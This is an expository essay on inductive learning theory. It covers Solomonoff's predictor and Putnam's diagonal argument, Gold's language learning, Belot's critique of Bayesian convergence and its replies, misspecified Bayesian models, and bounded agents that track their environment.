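Solomonoff's predictor detects every computable pattern, so by Putnam's theorem it cannot be computable, but Levin's version comes close to being computable. Let M(x) be the probability that a universal machine fed random bits prints something beginning with x. A program can estimate M(x) by running more and more inputs for longer and longer and adding up the weights of those that have printed x so far. The estimates never fall, and they converge to M(x). But the program can never determine how close its estimate is, because an input that has not yet printed x may still do so.

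Ordinary functions show why it helps to admit half-computable hypotheses. Suppose a program could list all the computable functions that return a number for every input, as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. Then g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 would also be such a function, but it would differ from each fₙ at input n and so be missing from the list. No program can therefore list them all. A program can, however, list all the functions in a wider class, which includes those whose programs sometimes run forever without answering. If the nth program never answers on input n, then g has no value there either, so g can appear on the list without contradiction. Similarly, the half-computable hypotheses include a mixture of them all, which is M.

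Sterkenburg asks whether this rescues the universal learning machine. If we treat the half-computable hypotheses as rival learning machines, M's total log loss on every sequence exceeds any rival's by at most a constant. M would then succeed wherever any machine could, which is the kind of justification for induction that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach looked for.

He concludes that the rescue fails, because a learning machine has to make predictions, and M's prediction is a ratio, M(x1)/M(x). A program can approximate both numbers from below, but a rise in the numerator raises the ratio, while a rise in the denominator lowers it. If the estimates start at 0.10 and 0.125, the prediction is 0.8. If the denominator then rises to 0.25, the prediction falls to 0.4, and if the numerator later rises to 0.20, the prediction returns to 0.8. The estimated ratio eventually converges, so the prediction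 is limit-computable, but the estimate can move further from the correct value along the way.

Sterkenburg uses Putnam's own construction to show that no program can approximate M's predictions from below. If one could, it could also confirm any prediction above one half, since its rising estimates would eventually pass that mark. A program could then search for a number of 1s after which M gives another 1 a probability above one half. The search must succeed, because endless 1s are a computable sequence and M converges on it. The program prints that many 1s, followed by a 0. It then searches for a further run of 1s after which M again gives another 1 a probability above one half, prints that run and another 0, and so on. The resulting sequence is computable, so M should converge on it. But M gives each of its infinitely many 0s a probability below one half, which is a contradiction.

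We could relax the standard once more and count every limit-computable predictor as a learning machine. The diagonal argument would still apply, because reversing the predictions of any limit-computable predictor gives a limit-computable sequence on which that predictor never converges. Sterkenburg shows that the same is true at every level of the standard hierarchy of uncomputability, so none of these classes contains a best learner.

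This second failure is milder than the one Putnam found, because the sequences that defeat M are uncomputable and M still converges in every computable environment. A defender could settle for that guarantee and stop claiming that M is a method. Sterkenburg replies in his 2026 chapter that a plain mixture of all the computable distributions would then serve just as well and never lose probability as a semimeasure does.

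He also considers how someone would use a limit-computable predictor. A forecaster who has to announce tonight the chance of rain tomorrow cannot wait for the predictor's estimates to settle, so she has to decide when to stop. If she follows a computable rule for stopping, her announcements are computable, and some computable sequence defeats them. Otherwise, she is relying on something no program could do, so she could not actually use the predictor.

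### Choosing among proposed theories

Putnam believed his theorem exposed a weakness in Carnap's approach that ordinary science does not share, because scientists invent theories and then test them. He described a method that lists theories in the order people propose them and predicts with the first one that fits all the data so far. If anyone proposes the true computable theory, the method will eventually adopt and keep it, since the data will refute every false theory ahead of it.

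But the method's success depends on where the theories come from. If a program supplies them, the program and the method together form a single computable predictor, and we can construct a sequence that reverses each of its predictions. On that sequence, each theory fails the first time the method uses it, and the program never supplies the true one. A list of all the computable theories would solve the problem, but no program can produce exactly that list.

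Putnam knew this, and left the supply of theories outside the method. Sterkenburg, who builds on earlier work by Kelly, Juhl and Glymour, answers that Carnap is entitled to the same supply. A Bayesian mixture that gives each theory a positive weight will also converge on the true one if it is there. Both methods miss some computable pattern if the supply is computable, and neither does if it is uncomputable and complete. Human imagination may be uncomputable, but it is hard to see how anyone could find out. Putnam's theorem stands, but it applies to every computable method and gives no special reason to reject Carnap's.

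### Gold's learner, which reaches the exact truth

A learner that drops refuted theories can arrive at exactly the right answer, which Solomonoff's predictor never does. In 1967 E. Mark Gold defined this kind of success precisely while studying how a learner could acquire a language. In his setting a language is a set of strings, and the learner guesses the language after each piece of data. It identifies the language in the limit if, from some point on, its guesses are all the same and all correct.

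Suppose an informant goes through every string and tells the learner whether it belongs to the language, and that a program can list the candidate languages, each with a membership test that always gives an answer. The learner guesses the first candidate that agrees with everything it has heard. Any wrong candidate listed before the right one disagrees with it about some string, and the informant will eventually reach that string. So the learner changes its guess only finitely many times before it settles on the right language. Like the ornithologist who sees only black ravens, it may never know that it has reached this point.

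Gold showed that a learner with an informant can identify any context-sensitive language. This broad class includes, for example, the set of strings made of some number of *a*'s, then as many *b*'s, then as many *c*'s. The method does not extend to all computable languages, because no program can list membership tests for all of them without including tests that run forever on some strings.

Learning is much harder from examples alone. Suppose the first candidate language contains only *a*, the second contains *a* and *aa*, the third adds *aaa*, and so on. One further candidate contains all of these strings. An adversary repeats *a* until the learner guesses the first language, as it must if it can learn that language. The adversary then repeats *aa* until the learner guesses the second, and so on. The learner eventually sees every string of the infinite language, but it never stops changing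 its guess. More computing power would not help, because the argument doesn't depend on how the learner works. All these languages are regular, which is among the simplest classes in formal grammar, so no learner can identify every regular language from examples alone.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a general test for when a learner can settle on the truth, if we ignore the limits of computation. Each hypothesis must be equivalent to a finite or infinite series of claims joined by "or", where the data would eventually refute each claim if it were false. If every swan is either black or white, "all but finitely many swans are white" passes the test, because it means that at most one swan is black, or at most two are, or at most three are, and so on. A third black swan would refute "at most two". "The language contains every string of *a*'s" fails the test for a learner who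 sees only examples from the language, because it can't be broken down this way.

*Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) considers an easier goal. From some point on, the learner must produce only new strings that belong to the language, but it need never identify the language. The main theorem is that some agent can do this for every countable list of candidate languages, provided each language is infinite so that new strings never run out.

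### Neth's dilemma

Neth uses Putnam's theorem to show that two common defences of Solomonoff's predictor conflict. When critics object that the choice of machine is arbitrary, defenders reply that predictions based on different machines converge in the long run. When critics object that the predictor is useless because nobody can compute it, defenders reply that people can compute approximations, for instance by limiting how long they search for short programs. But these approximations need not converge with one another, so anyone who relies on them can no longer use convergence to answer the first objection.

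A computable predictor must assign probability zero to its own diagonal sequence, because it assigns each symbol a probability of at most 1/2. The first n symbols therefore get at most 1/2ⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows. A different computable predictor may assign the same sequence a positive probability.

Laplace's rule and its repaired version, for example, both count as approximations to Solomonoff's predictor, since every computable method does on some universal machine. On the alternating sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, ..., the repaired learner soon becomes almost certain of each symbol, while Laplace's rule stays near one half, and their predictions remain apart however long the sequence runs.

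If we accepted only approximations that agree about which sequences have zero probability, they would all rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance, whereas Solomonoff's predictor was meant to rule out none. Lengthening the search as data arrive does not help either. If a program sets the schedule, the learner and its schedule together form one computable predictor, which has its own diagonal sequence.

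Neth also discusses the reply that an agent's real beliefs could be the uncomputable ones, and the approximation only an aid to calculation. He doubts that any physical agent could have such beliefs, because it seems able to represent and act on only computable ones. His dilemma is a problem for anyone who claims to have a usable prior that assumes only that the world is computable. It is not a problem for subjective Bayesians, who already regard a prior as expressing personal assumptions.

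Two computable learners can disagree about whether their predictions will converge. Before seeing any data, the repaired learner gives a probability of one half to endless alternation, and therefore to permanent disagreement with Laplace's rule. Laplace's rule gives endless alternation a probability of zero, so someone who trusted it completely would be certain that the two learners would converge.

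## Belot's Bayesian, a learner certain that it will find the truth

A learner who trusts Laplace's rule completely never expects to meet the alternating sequence that defeats it. All Bayesians share this confidence. On any question that the complete data would settle, a Bayesian is certain in advance that her beliefs will converge to the right answer. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, argued that this certainty is a defect in the Bayesian account of rationality. ("Orgulity" is an old word for pride.)

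### Two theorems about the long run

Paul Lévy proved the first theorem in 1937. A learner watches an endless sequence of bits and asks whether some hypothesis H about it is true, such as that it contains infinitely many 1s. She must update by Bayes' rule, and the complete sequence must settle whether H is true. Her probabilities must also be countably additive, which means that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Under these conditions, with probability 1, her degree of belief in H tends to 1 if H is true and to 0 if H is false.

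Some questions fail the second condition. In one of Belot's examples, a coin has an unknown bias and might be a nickel, a dime or a quarter. Endless tosses would reveal the bias but never the denomination.

The theorem works because claims about finitely many bits can approximate claims about the whole infinite sequence. Countable additivity ensures that, for any H and any ε > 0, there is a claim E about finitely many bits such that the learner gives a probability below ε to E and H differing in truth value. Once she has seen those bits, she knows whether E is true, and the expected gap between her belief in H and the truth is at most 2ε. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, her expected error tends to zero as she sees more bits. By Lévy's theorem, the error itself also tends to zero on every sequence outside a set of probability zero.

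All these probabilities are the learner's own. A gambler who starts out certain that a coin lands heads a third of the time is also certain that she has the truth. If the coin is fair, no run of tosses will change her mind. In *Pride and Probability*, Zaffora Blando quotes Brian Skyrms's reply to anyone who worries about the exceptional set: "The measure in question is your degree of belief." She takes the theorem to rule out one kind of scepticism, since a consistent Bayesian cannot doubt that she will learn from experience.

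David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the second theorem in 1962. If two Bayesians with countably additive probabilities agree about which events have probability zero, each is certain that their opinions will merge, meaning that the largest difference between their probabilities for any event will tend to zero as they see more of the same data.

This is a strong kind of agreement. Suppose one learner uses Laplace's rule and another starts as if she had already seen eight extra heads. After 1,000 tosses, half of them heads, they give the next head probabilities of 0.500 and 0.504, but their probabilities that the long-run share of heads exceeds 0.502 differ by about ten percentage points. After 100,000 tosses, again half of them heads, their probabilities for any event differ by at most about one percentage point.

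Laplace's rule and its repaired version do not meet the condition, because only the repaired version gives endless alternation a positive probability. In *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues (2018) suggest remedying such disputes by having each investigator give a small share of her prior weight to the others' opinions. The investigators then all agree about what is possible, so the theorem applies.

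### Will the heads ever stop?

Belot's learner watches an endless series of coin tosses and tries to decide whether the whole sequence belongs to a given set, such as the set of sequences that eventually repeat. One simple question is whether the coin eventually stops landing heads. No finite record can settle this, because a head could follow any run of tails, however long.

Suppose the learner gives half her prior weight to a fair coin and half to a coin that is fair until it sticks on tails for ever. The second coin has a 1/2 chance of being stuck from the start, a 1/4 chance of sticking after one toss, a 1/8 chance of sticking after two, and so on. This prior is open-minded in Belot's sense because, whatever she has seen, some further tosses would bring her probability that heads eventually stop appearing to at least one half, and others would bring it below one half.

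An adversary can exploit this by showing her tails until she thinks that heads have probably stopped, and then showing her a head.

| Tosses | Outcome | Her belief afterwards that heads stop for good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | head | 33% |
| 2–3 | tails | 58% |
| 4 | head | 6% |
| 5–9 | tails | 57% |
| 10 | head | 0.1% |
| 11–21 | tails | 57% |
| 22 | head | 0.00002% |

After a head at toss m, she needs m + 1 tails before her probability rises above one half again. If the adversary continues, heads keep appearing forever, but she never stops changing her mind. Belot says such a sequence "flummoxes" her prior.

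She is nevertheless certain that she will not be misled infinitely often. If the coin sticks, heads stop and her belief settles. If the coin is fair, the chance of a head at toss m followed by m + 1 tails is 1/2^(m+2). These chances sum to less than one in two million over all m from 20 onwards, and the sum shrinks towards zero for later starting points, so the probability of infinitely many such runs is zero.

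### Typical sequences

Belot instead measures the size of her failure using topology, the branch of mathematics that deals with closeness and limits. A set of sequences is nowhere dense if any finite opening can be followed by further tosses that put the sequence outside the set, whatever comes later. Zaffora Blando's example is the set of sequences in which the second toss of every pair matches the first. This set has as many members as the set of all sequences, but it is nowhere dense because a single mismatched pair puts a sequence outside it.

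A set is meagre if a finite or infinite list of nowhere dense sets covers it. For each n, the sequences with no heads after toss n form a nowhere dense set, because any finite run of tosses can be continued with a head after toss n. Together these sets cover all the sequences in which heads stop, so those sequences form a meagre set. A property is typical if the sequences that lack it form a meagre set, so containing infinitely many heads is typical.

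An equivalent test uses a game in which two players build a sequence by taking turns to add a finite block of tosses. A set is meagre exactly when the second player has a strategy that always keeps the finished sequence out of it. To flummox the open-minded learner, the second player can add enough tails on each turn to bring her belief above one half, and then a head. This works whatever the first player does, so the sequences that flummox her are typical, even though she gives them probability zero. Belot proves the same for every open-minded prior, and for any set that, like this one, is countable and always remains possible.

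Belot objects that a Bayesian cannot even admit that she might fail. He does not blame her for failing, since no method answers such a question correctly on every sequence, and his results also cover open-minded methods that use no probabilities. Changing the prior does not help. Someone who is sure the coin is fair fails only on the meagre set of sequences in which heads stop. If she becomes open-minded, she can recognise those sequences, but she fails on typical ones.

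Belot thinks it would be strange to rule out open-minded priors as irrational. He imagines recording, second by second, which of two points on Saturn's moon Hyperion is closer to the planet's centre, to find out whether the pattern eventually repeats. An astronomer who suspects chaos but allows for a very complicated cycle has no reason to let any finite record settle the question. A related problem affects every prior. A Bayesian who forecasts snow each day is certain that her probabilities will match the observed frequencies in the long run, both on days when she thinks snow likely and on days when she thinks it unlikely, but on typical sequences they do not match.

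### Is typicality a fair standard?

Cisewski and colleagues reply that typicality is a poor guide to what to believe. They take Belot to require that no one give probability 1 to a meagre set. But the sequences in which the share of heads tends to one half form a meagre set, and anyone who thinks a coin is fair gives that set probability 1. In the game, the second player can add tails until the share of heads falls below 1%, then heads until it rises above 99%, with more extreme targets on each turn. So on a typical sequence, the share of heads swings for ever between values near 0 and near 1. A learner who gave every meagre set probability zero would have to be certain of these swings before the first toss, and no data could change her mind.

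This refutes the requirement, but Nielsen and Stewart (2019), in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, deny that Belot needs it. On their reading, he asks only that a rational person sometimes be allowed to give failure a positive probability when failure is typical. A theory is then at fault if it forbids everyone to be modest in this way, but someone who believes a coin is fair does nothing wrong.

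Even the weaker version needs a reason to connect typicality with belief. Huttegger (2015), in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, doubts that there is one, because topology describes closeness and probability describes rational belief. Nielsen and Stewart have some sympathy with this doubt. The game suggests a limited connection, since failure is typical when an opponent who controls part of the data can always bring it about. This matters to a learner who faces someone with a copy of her program, as in Putnam's construction, but much less to one whose data don't depend on her beliefs.

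### Giving up countable additivity

Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, accepts that modesty should be permissible and rejects countable additivity instead. Bruno de Finetti had already argued against this assumption with a lottery that has one ticket for every whole number. If the lottery is fair, every ticket has the same chance of winning, but equal positive chances would add up to infinity and chances of zero would add up to zero. A countably additive Bayesian therefore cannot regard the lottery as fair. If probabilities need only add up over finite lists, each ticket can have probability zero while some ticket is certain to win.

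Elga's example uses two strange coins. The first behaves in any finite series of tosses like a coin that lands heads 10% of the time, but its share of heads in the infinite long run is 90%. The second does the reverse. Such a coin could change its bias at a randomly chosen toss, where each particular toss has probability zero of being chosen, as in de Finetti's lottery. A learner who gives each coin a probability of one half and sees about 10% heads becomes confident that the long-run share is 90%. But if the long-run share is 10%, the tosses will eventually show about 10% heads and she will become confident of the wrong answer, a failure to which she assigns probability 1.

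Cisewski and colleagues answer that she is less humble than she seems. After any finite number of tosses, she is certain that the change is still to come, so she always expects her current opinion to be right. They also describe two coins that both behave fairly in any finite series, so her belief about the long-run share stays at one half whatever she sees.

Nielsen and Stewart show that the approach extends beyond Elga's example. One of their constructions mixes an ordinary prior with a finitely additive one that gives every typical set probability 1. The resulting learner gives positive probability to each of her typical failures.

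In *Deceptive Credences*, Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2021) object that this learner can become certain of a falsehood. Suppose the two parts of her prior have equal weight. Before the first toss, she gives a probability of one half to the share of heads swinging for ever between values near 0 and values near 1. But the second part of her prior predicts one particular series of tosses. Once the coin departs from that series, only the ordinary part remains, and she becomes certain that the swings will not happen. She had given a probability of one half to this certainty being false, but she now acts as if it were true, so her earlier modesty does not affect her decisions.

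This objection does not apply to every finitely additive prior. Gong and colleagues describe another mixture, under which the probability of the endless swings stays the same whatever the data. A learner with this prior never becomes falsely certain about the swings, but only because she cannot learn anything about them. Nielsen and Stewart are right that Bayesians can be modest without contradicting themselves. But in all these examples, the modesty comes from breaking the link between finite data and the infinite sequence, and Lévy's theorem depends on that link.

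### Long finite runs

Huttegger's own solution is to interpret convergence as a claim about learning from a large but finite number of observations. In the coin problem, the learner could replace "heads stop for good" with "there are no heads between toss 1,000 and toss 1,000,000". Her prior gives a negligible probability to one of these being true and the other false, and she can check the second by observing a million tosses. The sequence that flummoxed her has a head at toss 1,534, so she would learn that the second statement is false.

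But the finite claim is only as good a substitute as her prior makes it. If a coin lands heads only on every ten-millionth toss, the finite claim is true even though heads keep occurring forever. Her prior gives such a coin a probability close to zero, and the argument provides no independent reason for this.

In *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth*, Huttegger (2022) says that his earlier method deals with the problem by treating distinctions that appear only at infinity as empirically meaningless. He now keeps those distinctions and replaces the endless sequence with one whose length is a "nonstandard" number, larger than every ordinary whole number. Suppose a learner who believes a coin is fair wants to know whether the last toss of this sequence lands heads. Her probability for heads stays at one half after any ordinary number of tosses, so she does not expect to approach the truth. Huttegger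 proves that convergence has a real chance of failing whenever tosses beyond every ordinary number would still add information about the question. A Bayesian can therefore be modest about some questions and confident about others, although her prior still determines which.

### Questions on which success is typical

Zaffora Blando asks how common Belot's problem is. She considers learners who give every finite series of tosses a positive probability. These learners converge to the truth on every sequence if a finite number of observations always settles the question, such as whether the first hundred patients in a trial all recovered. They also do so when estimating a quantity that each observation determines more precisely, such as a number whose binary digits appear one at a time.

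Their success is still typical, though not guaranteed, on any question that some method could eventually answer correctly on every sequence. It is also typical on questions where finite data can confirm one answer but not the other, such as whether a nonblack raven will ever appear.

The trouble begins one level higher in her classification, with questions like whether heads ever stop. At this level and every level above it, each learner of this kind with a computable prior faces some question on which she succeeds only for a meagre set of sequences. One such question is whether the sequence passes every test in a standard battery of computable tests for randomness relative to her own prior. She gives this a probability of 1 and never changes her mind, but typical sequences fail at least one of the tests.

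### What the learner can conclude

The convergence theorems describe only how well Bayesians expect to do. In *Deterministic Convergence and Strong Regularity*, Nielsen (2020) notes that Clark Glymour, John Earman and others have made this complaint, and he looks for conditions under which beliefs actually converge.

If the learner's prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives the true environment μ a positive weight w, then she will succeed with probability one. If F is the set of sequences on which she fails, dominance gives ξ(F) ≥ w μ(F). Because she is certain that she will succeed, ξ(F) is zero, so μ(F), the true probability that she fails, must also be zero.

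Sometimes she needs less than this. Belot reviews results by the statistician David Freedman on sources that produce independent outcomes with fixed chances. For a die, she only needs to give some probability to every range of chances around the true ones, however narrow. That is not enough if the source has infinitely many possible outcomes. For any two hypotheses about such a source, Freedman found a prior that meets this condition for the first but leads her to the second when the first is true.

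She cannot use the theorem to check whether she has a grain of truth, because the gambler who is wrong about the coin is just as certain of success. She also cannot use that certainty to choose between priors. If she gave some prior weight to the sequence that flummoxed her, as the repaired version of Laplace's rule does for alternation, she would be just as certain of success as before, and other sequences would still flummox her.

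## A learner too small to hold the true model

A Bayesian with little memory who lives in a complicated world can be fairly sure that her prior lacks a grain of truth, because every hypothesis she can store is too simple. More data will often lead her to the hypothesis closest to the truth, but it will still be false.

### The nearest wrong hypothesis

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. A learner considers only two possible biases, 0.5 and 0.3, and starts out thinking them equally likely. Each head multiplies her odds in favour of 0.5 by 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67, and each tail multiplies them by 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. The logarithm of the odds therefore grows on average by

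0.6 ln(0.5/0.3) + 0.4 ln(0.5/0.7) ≈ 0.17

per toss, which means that the odds typically grow by a factor of about e^0.17, or 1.19. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, they stand at about 29 million to one. She is practically certain, and she is wrong.

The growth rate is the difference between two KL divergences. Using natural logarithms, the divergence from the truth is 0.020 for a bias of 0.5 and 0.192 for a bias of 0.3. More generally, *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) proves that, under certain conditions, belief ends up confined to the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth.

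Her predictions stop improving once she has settled. She loses 1 bit per toss, while someone who knew the bias would lose 0.971. The difference of 0.029 bits per toss adds up to about 29,000 bits over a million tosses. Over the same tosses, Laplace's rule, which allows for every bias, would lose only about 9 bits more in total than someone who knew the bias.

Berk's set of nearest hypotheses can have more than one member, and then the learner's beliefs may never settle. Suppose the coin is fair and she considers only two probabilities of heads, 0.4 and 0.6, which are equally far from the truth. Her odds in favour of 0.6 are 1.5 raised to the power of heads minus tails. A lead of 50 heads is unremarkable after 10,000 tosses, yet it gives odds of about 640 million to one. But with probability 1 the lead will keep reversing, so she will become almost certain of each hypothesis infinitely often.

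The hypothesis nearest the truth in KL divergence can also be a poor choice for other purposes. If a coin lands heads 99% of the time and the only candidates are "always heads" and "fair", the first tail rules out "always heads" for good. The learner becomes certain that the coin is fair, although someone who always guessed heads would be right 99% of the time.

In all these examples the tosses are independent and the bias is fixed. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes a sequence without a fixed bias, in which each run is twice as long as the last: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. Laplace's estimate of the share of heads swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever. Anyone who guesses the side it favours is wrong for about the first third of each run. Guessing that each toss will match the one before is wrong only 19 times in the first million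 tosses.

A learner whose actions affect what she sees can also fail to settle. Suppose a seller charges either $3 or $2 for an item, and 40% of customers buy at $3 while 60% buy at $2. She considers two hypotheses. Under the first, 60% buy at either price, so she should charge $3. Under the second, 40% buy at $3 and 90% buy at $2, so she should charge $2. But sales at $3 fit the second hypothesis exactly, and sales at $2 fit the first. If she always charges the price that currently looks more profitable, the probability she gives each hypothesis hovers around one half, and she keeps changing the price. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, study learners like her, whose actions sometimes never converge.

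### When belief avoids the best available model

*Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extends results like Berk's to models with infinitely many parameters. The theorem requires conditions on how many hypotheses there are and how much prior weight lies near the best ones. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) reports that fairly ordinary problems can fall outside such guarantees.

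In their simplest example, a learner fits curves to points on a graph. Half the points lie exactly at the origin. The others have x values spread evenly between −1 and 1, and y values that are pure noise around zero. The learner's hypotheses include the flat line y = 0 and increasingly complicated polynomials. Each wrongly assumes that the noise is equally large everywhere, when there is none at the origin. The flat line is still the best hypothesis available, since it gives the correct average of y for every x and has the smallest KL divergence from the truth. It also starts with a substantial prior weight.

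Belief should therefore concentrate on the flat line. Instead, as data accumulated in Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments, it moved to more and more complicated models that predicted y badly. When they left out the points at the origin, which made the noise assumption true, ordinary Bayesian learning worked very well. They showed the failure by simulation rather than proof, although Grünwald and Langford had earlier proved a similar result for a more artificial problem.

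This happens because an average of wrong hypotheses can predict better than any one of them. In the fair-coin example, a learner who gives equal weight to biases of 0.4 and 0.6 predicts heads with probability 0.5, which is correct. With the curves, averaging many polynomials that agree near x = 0 and disagree elsewhere gives a narrow range of predictions at the origin and a wide range away from it, which matches the data better than any single hypothesis can. The mixture therefore has a lower log loss than the flat line, an effect Grünwald and van Ommen call hypercompression, but a higher squared error.

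A learner could never detect the problem from log loss alone. By dominance, a mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any hypothesis in it by at most a constant, even if all the hypotheses are false. So a misspecified Bayesian has a guarantee about her log loss, but no guarantee that she will identify the best model or do well by another measure.

Grünwald and van Ommen propose learning more slowly. Before updating, they raise the probability of the data under each hypothesis to a power η, called the learning rate. Setting η = 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating, and with η = 0 the data have no effect. In the example with biases of 0.5 and 0.3, η = 0.4 would reduce the growth in the log odds from 0.17 to 0.07 per toss. Their method, SafeBayes, uses the data to set η, which was about 0.4 in an example with 100 points. SafeBayes clearly outperformed ordinary Bayes when the model was wrong and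 did only slightly worse when the model was right. Choosing η by Bayesian updating instead did not slow learning enough. They leave open how often real data cause this failure, and recommend ordinary Bayes to anyone who cares only about log loss.

The AI alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a framework in which each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* gives the example "every other bit is a 0", which can be exactly true of a world far too complicated for the agent to specify. The agent judges each action by its worst expected result over the set. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives such a learner for a family of problems in which an agent repeatedly picks an option and collects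 a reward. If the agent knew the true set, it could guarantee a certain total reward. Over T rounds, the learner falls short of that total by an amount that grows roughly as √T, so its average shortfall tends to zero. It doesn't need to identify the whole set, because it can ignore possibilities that never arise. The learner runs in a reasonable time, but several slightly more general problems are NP-hard, so probably no fast method solves all cases of them. The guarantee also covers only the worst-case reward, which may be much lower than what the agent could have earned with a fuller model.

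### How much accuracy a bit of memory buys

A small learner also has to decide what to store. Lossy compression, which keeps an approximate copy of the data in fewer bits, has an exact theory that Claude Shannon founded. His rate-distortion function R(D) is the smallest number of bits per sample that allows an average error of at most D:

R(D) = min I(X; Y), over all ways of producing an approximation Y of the sample X with average error at most D.

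Here I(X; Y) is the mutual information, the number of bits that Y carries about X.

If the samples are independent and follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with variance σ², the least possible mean squared error with R bits per sample is

D = σ² × 2^(−2R).

Each extra bit divides the squared error by four, so it halves the typical error. Suppose daily temperatures have a standard deviation of 8 degrees.

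| Bits per reading | Squared error, as a share of the variance | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 8 degrees |
| 1 | 25% | 4 degrees |
| 2 | 6.25% | 2 degrees |
| 3 | 1.6% | 1 degree |
| 10 | 0.0001% | 0.008 degrees |

No finite number of bits brings the error to zero. Reaching these figures requires compressing long batches of readings together. Someone who stores one bit for each reading separately can at best record whether it was above or below average, which leaves 36% of the variance instead of 25%.

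The error persists because temperature is continuous. A coin toss has only two outcomes, so one bit is enough to record it exactly. With half a bit per toss, the best possible record of a fair coin gets about 11% of the tosses wrong.

When memory is scarce, the best approximation leaves out some parts of the world altogether. Suppose an agent has to store two independent Gaussian quantities, one with a variance of 64 and one with a variance of 1, and wants the smallest total squared error. The first three bits should all go to the first quantity, because each removes more error there than it would from the second. Those three bits reduce the first quantity's error to 1, the same as the second's. An agent with only three bits therefore keeps no record of the second quantity.

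All of this assumes that squared error is what matters. A farmer who worries only about frost would do better to use her one bit to record whether the temperature fell below freezing, even if she learned little about warm days from it.

### What small agents can aim for

If purpose determines which errors matter, we can judge an agent by how well it acts. The American social scientist Herbert Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality" in the 1950s for decision-making with limited knowledge and computing power. Simon's agent sets a target and takes the first option that meets it, a strategy he called satisficing. Suppose a homeowner receives offers spread evenly between $200,000 and $300,000 and accepts the first one above $280,000. On average, she will wait for five offers and sell for about $290,000. She can get this good enough outcome without a model of where the offers come from.

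That standard depends on where she sets the target. In 1995 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a stricter one, bounded optimality, which applies to an agent's whole program. For a given machine, class of environments and measure of performance, the bounded-optimal program is the one with the best expected performance among all the programs the machine can run. A machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so there is always a best one. The best program's model of the world may be false, because a truer model might use memory that the program needs for something else.

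Exact bounded optimality depends on small details of the machine, so Russell and Subramanian defined an asymptotic version. A program is asymptotically bounded optimal if there is a single constant k such that, on a machine k times as fast, the program does at least as well as the best program on the original machine in every sufficiently difficult case. This standard ignores constant factors in speed, much as Kolmogorov complexity ignores a constant number of bits.

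Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply a similar idea to human thinking. Under their standard, resource rationality, a person should choose the way of thinking with the greatest expected benefit after subtracting the value of the time and effort it takes. Suppose there is a 70% chance that route A is faster than route B. A driver can consult her beliefs only by imagining trips, and 70% of the trips she imagines favour A. If she follows a single imagined trip, she picks the faster route 58% of the time. Following the majority of three raises this to about 61%, and it approaches 70% as she imagines more. If the effort of imagining each trip is as bad for her as losing two percentage points of accuracy, she should stop after one, because two more trips would improve her accuracy by only about three points and take effort equivalent to four.

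### Tracking a world that stays the same

Under these standards, a small agent's best model can change with its circumstances. This idea is central to Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's big world hypothesis (2024). They argue that in many problems the world is far larger than the agent, so the agent cannot store the best fixed solution. It should instead keep revising an approximate solution to suit present conditions, which is called tracking. In *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024), Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues describe the agent's problem as choosing what information to take in, keep and discard.

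*On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (Sutton, Koop and Silver, 2007) showed that tracking can beat every converging method even when the rules of the world never change. *Investigating Experience* (Koop, 2008) reports the experiments in detail. In one of them, an agent wanders at random around a ring of twenty positions, ten black and ten white. From time to time it predicts the probability that its position is black, then looks at the colour. The agent cannot store its position. Its model is a single number w, which it converts to a probability using an S-shaped curve.

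Half the ring is black, so the best fixed prediction is a 50% chance of black, with an average log loss of 0.69 in natural units. After each look, the tracking agent instead changes w by α times its error, where α is the step size. If it starts at 50% with α = 4 and sees black, its next prediction is 88%. A second black raises this to 92%, and a white lowers it to 23%. Because the agent moves only one position at a time, the last colour it saw is a good guide to the next.

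| Share of time spent looking | Best step size tested | Average log loss when tracking | Average log loss of the best fixed prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 4 | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.45 | 0.69 |

The advantage comes from limited memory. An agent that could store a full map of the ring and estimate its own position would not need to keep changing its model.

One could object that the tracking agent does have a fixed model, since its rule for changing w stays the same and w could count as a memory of recent colours. On this view, the agent beats the fixed prediction because it remembers something, and whether it "converges" depends on which of its numbers we call the model. Another of Koop's experiments supports this reading. She let the agent adjust its own step size while it spent half its time looking. Its predictions never settled, but the step size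 it used to revise them always settled between 4.7 and 4.9 from starting values between 0.1 and 10, within the range that worked best in separate tests.

Koop also tested tracking on Go, using a small five-by-five board. Both programs estimated the chance of winning from the same set of local patterns of stones. The converging program learned one set of values from 250,000 practice games. The tracking program started each match with no knowledge and, before every move, learned from 10,000 simulated games that began at the current position. It won 62.5% of games when the patterns covered single points, and 86.5% when they covered areas of up to three by three, with less than half the computing time. The converging program had to use the same value for a pattern in every position. A stone in the centre, for example, is usually valuable, but in some positions only a corner move wins.

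General knowledge still helped. Koop reports tests that David Silver ran against an established Go program at its weakest setting. A version with only long-term values won 5% of games, one with only short-term values won 18%, and one with both won 32%.

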